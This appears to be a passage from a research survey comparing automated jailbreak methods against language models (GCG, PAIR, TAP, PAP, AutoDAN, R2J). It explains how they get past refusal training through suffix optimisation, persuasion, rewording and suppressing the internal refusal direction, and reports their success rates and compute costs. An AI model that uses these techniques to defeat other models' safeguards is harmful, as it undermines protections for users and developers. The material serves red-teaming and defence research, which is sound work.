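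Zeng and colleagues first generated 33,600 prompts from 42 requests and tested them on GPT-3.5. Logical appeals and endorsements by an authority were among the most effective techniques, while threats did poorly. The best technique varied with the subject of the request, so a developer couldn't solve the problem by blocking one or two techniques. In a second test, on 50 AdvBench requests, PAP succeeded at least 92% of the time against Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when allowed ten passes through the list of techniques, or up to 400 prompts per request. With three passes, it succeeded 68% of the time against Llama 2 and never against either of the Claude models of the time.

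Chao and colleagues ranked a different set of approaches from Zeng and colleagues, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. Chao and colleagues found that appeals to authority were usually the least effective of PAIR's three approaches. Role-play was the most effective, and Zeng and colleagues had deliberately left it off their list.

AutoDAN, which Liu, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2023, is partly a suffix-search method in readable form. It starts with a population of readable jailbreak prompts and improves them with a genetic algorithm: in each generation it keeps the best prompts, exchanges sentences and words between them, and has a language model reword some of the results. To decide which are best, it uses the same kind of loss as GCG, so the attacker needs the target model's probabilities, although not its gradients. (Another method from 2023, which uses gradients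 to write readable text one token at a time, has the same name.)

AutoDAN-Turbo doesn't use the probabilities, but it adds a memory. When a change of wording raises the judge's score, a language model summarises the change as a strategy and stores it in a library. The attack can reuse the strategy when another request meets a similar refusal, whereas PAIR and TAP keep nothing from one request to the next. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) compares this reuse to the way human testers carry a trick from one problem to another. It also cites a comparison in which TAP did better than AutoDAN-Turbo, so the library doesn't necessarily make up for a weaker search.

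*Rewrite to Jailbreak* (R2J) improves the attacker model by updating its weights. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the highest-scoring rewordings found so far, had it reword those again, scored the results and repeated the process. R2J is designed to change only the wording, without adding a fictional setting or a persona. Once trained, the attacker model can reword new requests or attack a different target model without further training.

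On 520 AdvBench requests to Llama 2, R2J succeeded 75% of the time as measured by phrase matching, compared with 53% for AutoDAN and 25% for PAIR. Huang and colleagues could not run AutoDAN on GPT-3.5 because they had no access to its weights. R2J's lead over PAIR is hard to interpret because R2J's attacker model trained on rewordings of the same requests it was scored on, whereas PAIR started from scratch on each request. R2J also ranked first on Llama 2 when a judge rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, but its average of 3.79 was only slightly above the 3.72 for a method that generates suffixes.

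### Drift, refusal and the judge

GCG leaves the request intact and adds tokens to it. A rewriting attack can change the request itself, and the easiest way to get an answer is to make the request less harmful. This problem is called topic drift. For example, an attacker model instructed to get Alder to explain the vanishing coin might instead produce a prompt about the history of coin tricks. Alder would answer it, and a judge that didn't check the answer against the original request would record a jailbreak.

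TAP's evaluator checks each prompt for drift from the original request before it is sent. Without this check, off-topic prompts can fill all ten places in the next round and push out the on-topic ones. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that this is why the success rate fell when they removed the check.

R2J handles drift by having the evaluator also rate, from 1 to 5, how similar the new wording is to the original request. This rating is added to the harmfulness rating, so an exact copy of the request that gets a flat refusal scores 5 + 1 = 6, the same as a loose paraphrase that gets a moderately harmful reply (3 + 3). In the final results, a reworded request with a similarity below 3 counts as a failure. The evaluator can also rate similarity generously. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, it gave 4 out of 5 to a rewrite that changed a request for fake news that would cause panic into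 a request for a fictional article that would cause hesitation and uncertainty.

The attacker model can also refuse, because most chatbots have had refusal training. Zeng and colleagues trained their own rewriter partly because existing models often declined to reword harmful requests. When Chao and colleagues compared attacker models against Vicuna, GPT-3.5 did worst despite being by far the largest. It succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 88% for Mixtral and 78% for Vicuna itself. They blame GPT-3.5's safety training and its trouble with the output format that PAIR requires. Researchers now usually avoid the problem by using open-weight models with the refusal training removed.

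Attacker models can also refuse in subtler ways. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026), four reasoning models held conversations of up to ten turns with nine target models. DeepSeek-R1 often got a harmful answer and then withdrew, citing ethical concerns. Qwen3 235B regularly announced its persuasive strategy to the target model, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. A low success rate in these tests may be due more to the attacker model's training than to the target model's defences.

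The judge decides when the attack stops, so a missed jailbreak makes the attack abandon a prompt that worked, and a false alarm makes it stop with one that didn't. Chao and colleagues tested six judges on 100 labelled replies and chose Llama Guard, an open-weight safety classifier, because it had few false alarms (7%). But it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks, so PAIR probably succeeded more often than they reported.

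Franco had the opposite problem, in that many apparent successes were false. His panel of judges confirmed only 15.5% of PAIR's apparent successes against Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 54.4% of TAP's, although the same model scored replies during both attacks. One likely reason is that PAIR could collect 96 replies per request, which gave the scorer many chances to make a mistake. Since PAIR stops at the first apparent success, some of these false successes may also have ended searches that would have succeeded later.

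A better judge seems to help select a good prompt but not to help the attacker model write one. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two small attacker models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B, and changed only the judge inside the loop. A separate classifier then scored all the replies. Success rates were nearly the same with every judge when any of 25 attempts could count, but stronger judges did better when only the judge's highest-rated prompt counted. The result may not extend to larger attacker models, which might make better use of accurate feedback.

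### How much the attacker model's ability matters

In the same study, Panfilov and colleagues measured the attacker model's effect on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned 22 open-weight models on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusal training. They then tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target models, with 29 targets in all, on 50 HarmBench requests. The attacks were PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo, which escalates gradually over several turns. For each pairing, they kept the success rate of the best attack.

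More capable models were better attackers. An attacker model's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. The paper reports a rank correlation above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another, both of which are very strong. More capable target models were also harder to jailbreak, so the capability gap between attacker and target matters more than either model's score alone.

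To measure the gap, Panfilov and colleagues convert each test score p to log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and subtract:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

They fitted a separate line for each target model. The median line is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

If the attacker and target models have the same score, the predicted success rate is 31%. If the attacker model scores 60% and the target model 80%, it falls to 8%. With the scores reversed, it is 71%.

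Four early Llama models were much more robust than their general-knowledge test scores would predict, and the median line leaves them out. Safety training can evidently matter a great deal, and the test doesn't measure it. The line is still a useful warning that a robust target model may do worse next year, without having changed, because better open-weight attacker models have come out.

Panfilov and colleagues also use the line to forecast that human testers will become less effective as models improve. This forecast is much more speculative because it treats a person as an attacker model with an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, and small differences in score near the top of the scale have large effects. Against an attacker that scores 90%, raising the target's score from 90% to 95% lowers the predicted success rate from 31% to 11%. A few faulty test questions could account for much of such a difference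 in score.

An attacker model's success correlated most strongly with its scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, and less with its scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion may be the underlying skill, but strong models do well on nearly everything, so the correlations can't show which abilities make a good attacker.

Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment suggests that reasoning ability helps an attacker model. Their 70 harmful requests rarely worked when sent directly to the target models. When attacker models conversed with the targets, at least one pairing of attacker and target got the highest harm score on 68 of the 70 requests. The paper's headline success rate of 97.14% is this share of requests, not the success rate of a typical attack. Claude 4 Sonnet gave replies with the highest harm score to only 2.86% of the requests, while DeepSeek-V3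 did so for 90%.

The control experiment used DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before it answers, as the attacker model on a random subset of the requests. The targets' replies to V3 had an average harm score of 0.89 on a scale up to 5, compared with 1.85 for replies to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base. This is decent evidence that reasoning helped, although R1's training also differed in other ways. Reasoning was not enough, though, since Qwen3 235B also reasons but averaged only 0.55 because it tended to reveal its plan to the targets.

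Specialised training can make up for a lack of general ability. A later update of the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes attacker models with only a billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to jailbreak much larger ones. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their line could miss such cases, but add that attacker models trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones.

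All this makes it harder to compare target models that researchers tested at different times. Franco attacked Claude Fable 5 with a version of Qwen3 32B and, some months later, Fable 5.1 with a version of the newer Qwen3.8 27B. PAP's success rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%, which could be due to the change of attacker model or the change of target. Franco argues against the first explanation because a better attacker model should have helped every attack about equally, and TAP's success rate rose only from 9.7% to 12.1% once he left out empty replies. But PAP may depend more on how well the attacker model writes, because it gets a single try without feedback, while TAP can recover from a poor first prompt. Running the newer attacker model against Fable 5 would separate the two explanations, but Franco has not done so.

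## Theory and studies of model internals: why each method works

A jailbreak can fail because the model refuses from the start, or because it opens its reply as the attacker wanted and then gives nothing useful. *TASO* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) argues that suffix search is better at preventing initial refusals and prompt rewriting is better at preventing useless replies, so the two methods should complement each other.

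### Two chances multiplied

The argument sorts replies by how they open:

P(success) = P(compliant opening) × P(success | compliant opening) + P(refusing opening) × P(success | refusing opening)

The second product is usually small, because a model that begins with "Sorry" seldom goes on to answer. The first product therefore accounts for most of the attacker's chance of success.

GCG works on the first factor of that product because its loss depends only on the reply's opening, while PAIR works more on the second because its judge scores the whole reply. A rewritten prompt can also specify a particular opening, though Wang and colleagues expect this to work less well than a suffix.

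Suppose Alder, the chatbot that won't explain conjuring tricks, has a 1% chance of explaining the trick if its reply opens with a refusal, whichever attack is used. The other numbers might be as follows.

| Attack | Compliant opening | Explanation after that opening | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 30% | 2% |
| Suffix | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Rewriting | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Both | 60% | 90% | 54% |

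The suffix alone gains 17 percentage points and rewriting alone gains 8, but together they gain 53, because the factors multiply.

Raising one factor adds little to the product if the other is close to zero. If Alder explains the trick only 1% of the time even after saying "Sure", a suffix that raises the chance of "Sure" from 2% to 95% brings the success rate to only about 1%. There is also little to gain if one method already succeeds most of the time. If rewriting alone gets a compliant opening 95% of the time, and an explanation follows 90% of those openings, it succeeds about 86% of the time, and adding a perfect suffix could raise that only to 90%.

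The formula is true of any attack, provided that every reply counts as opening one way or the other. The last row of the table also assumes that each method keeps its full effect when the other is present, which may not hold. Without an attack, Alder opens with "Sure" mostly when it was fairly likely to answer anyway. A suffix that forces "Sure" in the remaining cases adds replies that are more likely to turn into refusals halfway through, which lowers the second factor. Wang and colleagues did measure a rise in that factor on Llama 2 7B, from 70% to 88%, when they refined the text around a suffix, but experiments on hybrids are needed to show whether the two effects combine.

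### How a suffix takes over the end of the prompt

Studies of model internals can test whether the methods act on different things inside the model. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates in a series of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) step transforms each token's activations separately. The model computes the first token of its reply from the activations at the end of the prompt, in the marker that starts its turn. A suffix or a rewording can change how the reply begins only by changing those activations.

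Some of the evidence is correlational and comes from comparing activations with and without an attack. Stronger evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change the activations while the model runs and see whether the reply changes.

Ben-Tov and colleagues did both for GCG suffixes, mainly on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, with checks on Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later stretch of text at a time. Nearly every jailbreak failed when they cut the suffix off from the marker, while cutting it off from the first words of the reply rarely made a difference. They also paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same request and copied the attention outputs at the marker from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

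To test whether the suffix uses this route only to produce "Sure", Ben-Tov and colleagues prefilled the reply with the compliant opening and blocked the route again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the jailbreaks still failed. Since prefilling sets the first factor to 1, the suffix must affect the second factor as well.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured how much of the attention output at the last token before the reply comes from each part of the prompt:

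share of a part = (contribution of the part · total output) / |total output|²

If a suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0), so the suffix's share is 12/16 = 75% and the request's is 4/16 = 25%. On 30 harmful requests, GCG suffixes had over 1.5 times the share of any other kind of added text, including random words, irrelevant prose, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak. The request's own share almost disappeared. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking.

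Suffixes that hijack more strongly tend to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was moderate, at 0.55 in the layer where it was highest. It persisted among attacks that ended in refusal, so it isn't just a by-product of success.

Some evidence suggests that the link is causal. When Ben-Tov and colleagues added a reward for hijacking to GCG's loss, the average share of requests on which a suffix worked rose from 11% to 21% for Gemma 2 and from 2% to 9% for Llama 3.1. For Qwen2.5 it rose from 35% to 39%, which is within the margin of error. They also weakened the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to the marker. On a set of prompts chosen so that about 60% succeeded, this cut success to 9% for Gemma 2, 16% for Qwen2.5 and 24% for Llama 3.1, and lowered scores on ordinary tasks by at most about two points.

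None of these tests used prompts from an attacker model. The closest substitute, the handwritten jailbreak, hijacked less than GCG did. But when Ben-Tov and colleagues started GCG from handwritten jailbreak text instead of exclamation marks, hijacking was strong from the first steps, and the suffixes mostly improved about as much as they did with the added reward. Readable text and optimised tokens can apparently work through the same mechanism.

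### Attention slipping

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured how the model's attention to the harmful request changes during a GCG search. They ran GCG on 100 AdvBench requests against Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They added up the attention on the request just before the model writes its first token, then divided it by the amount the request receives when it stands alone. For Gemma 2, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. It also fell for the other three models.

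Attention weights sum to one, so any added text takes some attention away from the request. But the suffix had 60 tokens throughout, so a change in length can't explain this fall in attention.

Hu and colleagues also found this pattern in AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that evolves readable prompts, and in many-shot jailbreaking, which puts a series of invented dialogues before the request, each with a harmful question and a compliant answer. Neither attack gave them a convenient series of prompts running from failure to success, so they made one by replacing part of the text around the request with the letter "x" and then replacing less and less of it. As more of the real text remained, the attacks succeeded more often and attention to the request fell.

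This is weaker evidence than the GCG result. Almost any meaningful text would probably draw more attention than a row of x's, so some of the fall might have occurred with harmless text too. Ben-Tov and colleagues did compare against harmless text, so their claim that GCG is unusual is more convincing.

Hu and colleagues did not measure attention for PAIR, so it is unknown whether attention slips when an attacker model rewrites the prompt. AutoDAN is only a partial substitute, since it selects its prompts by the same kind of loss as GCG. The measure may also be hard to apply to PAIR, because it tracks attention to the original request, which a thorough rewrite may no longer contain.

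Hu and colleagues did include PAIR's prompts when they tried to reverse slipping. They divided the attention scores by a number T below 1 before the model turned them into weights, which widens the differences in attention between tokens. For example, two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 normally get 73% and 27% of the attention, but with T = 0.4 they get 92% and 8%. On a pool of previously successful prompts from GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking, the intervention lowered the success rate from 100% to an average of 51%, ranging from 28% for Gemma 2 to 75% for Mistral.

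The result doesn't establish that slipping causes jailbreaks. The change favours whichever token already has more attention, and after a strong attack that may well be part of the jailbreak text. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence could work either by refocusing the model on the request or by obscuring the request so completely that the model answers something harmless. The pooled figure also doesn't show how PAIR's prompts fared.

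### The refusal direction

Attention shows where information comes from, but not how it affects the decision to refuse. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a simple internal signal for refusal. They subtracted a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, which gives a list of numbers called the refusal direction. Removing this component from the activations made chat models stop refusing, and adding it made them refuse even harmless questions, such as one about the benefits of yoga.

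Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, used this direction to compare GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of handwritten jailbreaks. They attacked three open-weight models, including Llama 3 8B, with 400 HarmBench requests. For the successful attacks, they computed the average difference between the activations of the attack prompt and those of the original request. With all four methods, this difference pointed opposite to the refusal direction far more closely than chance would explain.

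That comparison is correlational, but Yu and colleagues followed it with an intervention. They reset the attacked requests' values along the refusal direction to the average for harmful requests and changed nothing else. For example, if that average were 6 and an attack had lowered a request to 1, they would set it back to 6. This disabled all four attacks almost completely, with no visible loss in the quality of the replies.

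This is the best evidence that GCG and PAIR end in the same internal change, but restoring the refusal direction might well block an attack that had worked in an entirely different way, since adding it makes a model refuse even questions about yoga. Together, the two results support the narrower conclusion that successful attacks of all four kinds weaken this signal, and that the attacks don't work if it stays strong. Other changes may also matter.

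In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) tested whether a suffix optimised only to weaken the signal could jailbreak Llama 2 7B. They kept GCG's search but replaced its loss with the squared size of the activations along the refusal direction, measured either at one layer and position or averaged over all layers and positions. Each version ran for 200 steps and produced one suffix for many requests.

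| Method | Replies without a refusal phrase | Replies judged harmful by HarmBench's standard |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 39% | 0% |
| Standard GCG | 76% | 0% |
| Suffix aimed at one layer and position | 84% | 4% |
| Suffix aimed at all layers and positions | 91% | 1% |
| Direction removed from the activations | 98% | 62% |

The suffix aimed at all layers nearly eliminated refusal phrases, but the model's answers were still almost always harmless.

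The last row shows that Llama 2 could give harmful answers once the refusal direction was removed, so the suffixes must have produced a different internal state from direct removal or damaged the replies in some other way. A longer search might have come closer to the effect of direct removal. Cakar and colleagues suggest that the broader loss did better on refusal phrases because the model spreads refusal over many layers, but they note that that loss may just have given the search a more informative gradient.

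### Do the two methods end in the same change?

The refusal direction mixes harmfulness with refusal, because harmful requests differ from harmless ones both in being harmful and in making the model refuse. *HARC* (2026) separates a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal and finds that the two clearly differ in some layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It hypothesizes that some jailbreaks suppress refusal whether or not the model still represents the request as harmful.

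Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured recognition of harmful requests separately from what they call refusal writing. For recognition, they trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the output of the attention steps. For refusal writing, they calculated how much each MLP step changes the log odds of refusal words against compliant ones. If a step raises the odds from 2:1 to 8:1, it has written ln 8 − ln 2 ≈ 1.4 units of refusal.

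Weng and colleagues compared 18 models before and after chat and safety training. They found that the training increased refusal writing in every model but did not systematically improve recognition of harmful requests. The models could already distinguish these requests before this training. An attack can therefore succeed while leaving recognition largely intact.

The attacks differed on these measures in three models. Prompts from PAIR and AutoDAN kept some of the harmfulness signal but led to weak refusal writing, and often succeeded. GCG's prompts led to nearly as much refusal writing as plain harmful requests, and succeeded less often. ReNeLLM, which rewords a request and nests it inside another task, had the weakest recognition and the highest success rate. So two attacks that rewrite the request can have different internal effects.

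This seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who found that GCG and PAIR both weaken the refusal signal. But they averaged only over successful attacks, while Weng and colleagues averaged over all of each attack's prompts, including failures. If most GCG prompts failed, their average would resemble that of refused requests even if the successful ones looked just like PAIR's. The comparison is also correlational. A fairer test would compare successful prompts from both methods on the same requests.

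On present evidence, successful attacks of both kinds probably weaken the model's refusal signal, but in partly different ways. How much combining them adds depends on how far each lowers the signal alone. Suppose Alder refuses whenever its refusal signal is above 5, and the question about the coin produces a signal of 10. If a suffix and a rewording each lower the signal by 3, neither works alone, but both together do. If each lowers it by 6, either is enough, and the second adds nothing. So even if both methods work by weakening the same signal, combining them could help a lot against a model that resists each one alone, but little against a model that either one already breaks.

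Even if the two methods work through different mechanisms, their gains might not add up. A strong GCG suffix reduces the influence of the rest of the prompt at the point where the reply begins. In a hybrid attack, the rest of the prompt includes the rewritten request, so the suffix might weaken the effect of the rewriting that was meant to improve the answer.

### Larger models and models that reason

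Most of these measurements come from open-weight models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, and there are signs that size matters. Cakar and colleagues attacked four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 with a faster version of suffix search, which optimises a blend of tokens and gradually forces it towards single ones. By phrase matching, the attack succeeded 58% of the time with 1 billion parameters, 34% with 4 billion and never with 12 billion. (It always succeeded on the smallest model, with 270 million, but that model's replies had become incoherent.)

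Cakar and colleagues suggest that larger models may encode refusal in a more distributed way, so a single refusal direction would capture it less well. They didn't measure this, and there are simpler explanations. The search had the same limited number of steps for every model, and the larger models may have had more effective safety training.

Weng and colleagues studied more recent models, some with about 30 billion parameters. In one intervention, they copied attention outputs from harmful requests into harmless ones. On Gemma 4 12B, this raised refusals of the harmless requests from 14 to 58 out of 100. When they also restored the original output of some later MLP steps, refusals fell back to 16. This is good evidence that recognition in the attention steps leads to refusal through the MLP steps. With reasoning switched on, however, the same copying raised refusals only from 8 to 9. Perhaps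 the finished reasoning, which the model can draw on when it starts to answer, had already determined whether it would refuse.

In six Qwen reasoning models, refusal writing stayed weak during the reasoning and jumped just before the answer, while harmful and harmless requests remained distinguishable in the activations throughout. For such models, the "compliant opening" in the two-factor argument should probably be the start of the answer. Kim and colleagues judged that GCG would need too much compute to target it.

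Outside researchers can't repeat these measurements on a closed model. A refusal there may also come from a separate filter, which a suffix that removes the model's refusal signal would not affect.

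## Controlled comparisons: success, cost and detection

If suffix search mainly prevents refusals and prompt rewriting mainly prevents useless replies, the better method should depend on which problem is more common with a given model. Several research groups have tested both methods on the same requests, and the better method did vary with the model, as well as with the budget, the judge and the defence. On Vicuna, an old model, some results favoured suffix search and others favoured prompt rewriting.

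### Success rates

The largest comparison is HarmBench (2024), in which Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. PAIR and TAP used the open-weight model Mixtral to write prompts and to judge replies during the attack. A classifier that took no part in the attacks scored the final replies. These are some of the results on the 400 text requests, with the unaltered request as a baseline.

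| Target model | GCG | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN | Unaltered request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.5% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna 13B | 67.0% | 47.5% | 54.8% | 65.5% | 19.8% |
| Orca 2 7B | 46.0% | 57.3% | 57.0% | 71.0% | 39.0% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% | 72.5% | 61.3% |

GCG had a higher success rate than PAIR on 16 of the 19 models tested with both, averaging 54% compared with 46%. (The paper reports 41% for PAIR, but that average includes closed models, which GCG couldn't attack directly.) TAP came closer to GCG, at 51%.

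GCG had its largest relative lead over PAIR on Llama 2, where it succeeded 2 to 3.5 times as often, depending on the model's size. This fits the two-factor argument. Llama 2 mostly refuses outright, so forcing a compliant opening can help most there.

SOLAR's developers took no specific safety measures in training, and the unaltered request succeeded more often than either GCG or PAIR. An attack can lower the success rate because GCG's gibberish or PAIR's rewording may spoil a request that the model would have answered anyway. On such a model, the ranking reflects how well each attack preserves the request more than how well it defeats refusal training.

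Success also depends on the type of request. A quarter of the 400 requests ask for copyrighted text, and almost no attack works on those, which lowers every average. Another quarter come with a passage of background material. On these, PAIR and GCG did about equally well against Vicuna 7B, at 82% and 80%, but on the standard requests GCG led by 90% to 66%.

HarmBench's classifier counts a reply as a success if the model clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if the code it writes doesn't run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate the effects of safety training from general ability. Prompt rewriting may produce more accurate answers than GCG, but the rule doesn't measure that advantage.

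In the PAIR paper, the order on Vicuna is reversed. Chao and colleagues ran both attacks on the 100 JailbreakBench requests, and PAIR succeeded on 88% of them, compared with 56% for GCG. Against the same 13-billion-parameter model, on HarmBench's standard requests, GCG had succeeded 87% of the time and PAIR 59%. (On Llama 2, PAIR scored 4% and GCG 2%, a difference of two requests.)

The judge may explain much of the reversal. Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard, which missed 47% of the real jailbreaks in their own test. PAIR could keep trying, up to 90 times, until Llama Guard flagged a success, whereas GCG had one reply per request. With such a judge, a true GCG success rate of 87% would be measured as only about 47%, even lower than the 56% they found. HarmBench may instead favour GCG, because PAIR stops as soon as Mixtral labels a reply a success and gets no second try if the final classifier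 labels it a failure.

### Time and money

Chao and colleagues also recorded the resources each attack used. Against Vicuna, PAIR took an average of 34 seconds to find a jailbreak and cost 2.6 cents in fees. GCG took 1.8 hours, about 190 times as long, and used 72 gigabytes of memory on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. PAIR used only 366 megabytes of ordinary memory, but that figure excludes the language models, which ran on other companies' hardware.

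GCG's running time varies with the code and the size of the target model. Mazeika and colleagues report 20 minutes per request for 7-billion-parameter models on the same kind of processor.

An attacker also has to pay for the requests that fail. On Vicuna, PAIR's 88 successes took an average of 10 prompts each and the 12 failures used all 90, or 22 prompts per jailbreak overall. On Llama 2, the four successes took an average of 56 prompts each and the other 96 requests used all 90, or about 2,200 prompts per jailbreak. At a quarter of a cent per prompt, a jailbreak costs about 6 cents against Vicuna and between $5 and $6 against Llama 2.

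The same calculation for GCG gives very different results depending on the success rate used. At HarmBench's rate of 32.5% on Llama 2 and 20 minutes per run, a jailbreak takes about three runs, or an hour of processor time, but at the 2% in the PAIR paper it takes 50 full runs. The disagreement about GCG's success rate therefore affects the processor time per jailbreak far more than the disagreement about its speed. An attacker who finds a universal suffix can also reuse it for many requests, which reduces the time per jailbreak.

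### Equal computing power

Running times depend on hardware, so Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count arithmetic operations instead. They borrow the idea of a work factor from computer security, where engineers rate a system by the effort needed to break it. Their unit is the TFLOP, a trillion additions or multiplications. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2 × N × L operations. The costs of one step are then

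GCG step = (128 + 3) × 2 × N_target × L_search + reply + judge

PAIR step = 2 × N_attacker × L_attacker + reply + judge

The 128 is the number of candidate suffixes that GCG tests per step in this study, a quarter of the usual number. The 3 accounts for computing the gradient, which takes about as much compute as three ordinary passes. L_search is the length of the request plus the suffix, and L_attacker is the length of what the attacker model reads and writes.

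Suppose the target model and the judge have 8 billion parameters each and the attacker model has 7 billion. Ehghaghi and colleagues give typical lengths of about 100 tokens for the request and suffix, 250 for the reply and 2,000 for the judge's input. If the attacker model processes 700 tokens, the compute required, in TFLOPs, is as follows.

| Part of the step | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Testing candidates and computing the gradient | 210 | 0 |
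| Writing a new prompt | 0 | 10 |
| Target model's reply | 4 | 4 |
| Judge | 32 | 32 |
| Total | 246 | 46 |

One GCG step uses as much compute as five PAIR steps. The judge accounts for most of PAIR's compute, while an attacker who uses GCG could wait until the end of the search to run one. Without a judge in either attack, one GCG step uses as much compute as 15 PAIR steps.

The gap in compute is much wider at the original settings. One pass over 100 tokens takes 1.6 TFLOPs, so GCG's 500 steps with 512 candidates each would take 500 × 515 × 1.6, or about 412,000 TFLOPs. PAIR's maximum of 90 prompts would take about 4,100 TFLOPs, a hundredth as much.

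Ehghaghi and colleagues gave each attack at most ten steps on 200 HarmBench requests and repeated everything with ten random seeds. They measured the average computation per request that each attack needed to reach a 50% success rate.

| Target model | TFLOPs to reach 50%: GCG | TFLOPs to reach 50%: PAIR | Success in ten steps: GCG | Success in ten steps: PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 | 16 | 99% | 99% |
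| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 | 39 | 73% | 97% |
| Tulu 3 8B (fully trained) | 504 | 72 | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | never | 31 | 36% | 98% |

On this measure, PAIR beat GCG on every model in the table, whereas GCG usually beats PAIR in HarmBench. A third attack, which picks at random from a set of handwritten disguises for the request, used fewer resources than both on every model tested. The ranking was almost the same on JailbreakBench.

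The ten-step limit partly explains the reversal. Ten steps with 128 candidates each make 1,280 evaluations, 0.5% of the number GCG used in 2023. A search that short will often change only a few of the suffix's twenty tokens. Ten steps suit PAIR well because it finds most of its jailbreaks in the first few rounds.

The judge is also biased towards PAIR, which is a more serious problem. It is given the attacker model's prompt instead of the original request, so it can't detect topic drift. In the paper's example of a successful PAIR attack, the original request was for help with downloading pirated files without getting caught. By the tenth step, the prompt asked how to set up a program for sharing open-source software. The target model gave a harmless explanation, and the judge recorded a jailbreak. GCG keeps the original request, so topic drift can't inflate its score. PAIR's 98% against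 Qwen3 4B is probably too high, but the paper doesn't show by how much.

The published totals also don't match the formulas. Against the Tulu 3 base model, before any chat training, GCG reached 50% at 59 TFLOPs and PAIR at 11, and both figures are well below the compute needed for a single step. Their ratio is still about five, as the formulas predict, so the relative compute figures look more reliable than the absolute ones.

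Together with HarmBench, these results suggest that PAIR works better with little computing power and that GCG often overtakes it with a lot. But only GCG was tested with the larger amount. With the computing power of a full GCG run, PAIR could send about 9,000 prompts per request instead of 90, and none of these studies tested that. Repeating unaltered requests often worked against Llama 2 in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, so 9,000 varied prompts might do very well.

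Counting operations also makes large models look safer against GCG than they are. GCG needed 20 times as much computing to reach a 50% success rate on Qwen2.5 7B as on the 0.5B version. Much of that increase comes from running a larger model, since the 7B version has about 15 times as many parameters and each pass takes proportionally more computing. The larger model was also more resistant, with GCG's success rate in ten steps falling from 99% to 73%. With longer searches, Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within model families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

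### Calls to the target model

A company that runs a chatbot can't see how much computing an attacker does. It sees only the prompts that arrive, and each one is a chance to notice the attack and block the account. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, therefore reduce the credit for a success according to the number of calls it took:

score of a success = 1 − 0.2 × (K / N)²

K is the number of calls to the target model after the first, and N is the maximum allowed. A failure scores 0, a success on the first call scores 1, a success that takes half the allowed calls scores 0.95, and one that takes all of them scores 0.8.

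They applied this to GCG with 250 steps, PAIR with 20 steps and a version of PAP that sends a single persuasive prompt. The targets were three older open-weight models, and the requests came from JailbreakBench. Each cell gives the ordinary success rate, then the discounted one.

| Target model | GCG | PAIR | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 54% → 45% | 17% → 14% | 16% → 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% → 39% | 31% → 25% | 25% → 25% |
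| Zephyr 7B | 53% → 45% | 60% → 48% | 61% → 61% |

The order of GCG and PAIR stays the same on all three models. The main change is that PAP, which receives no penalty, overtakes PAIR on Vicuna and, by 0.2 percentage points, on Mistral.

A success always scores at least 0.8, so the discount can reverse the ranking of two attacks only if the weaker one's raw success rate is at least 80% of the stronger one's. On Vicuna and Mistral, PAIR's success rate was too far below GCG's for the number of calls to change the ranking. The rates were close enough only on Zephyr, where the result depends on how Menon and Cheng counted calls.

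PAIR's discounted rates are exactly 0.8 times its raw rates, so every success received the maximum penalty, as if it had taken all 20 steps. An attacker would normally stop at the first success, which PAIR often finds early. GCG's penalty is harder to justify because its steps run on the attacker's own copy of the model, and the provider would see only the finished suffix, in a single call.

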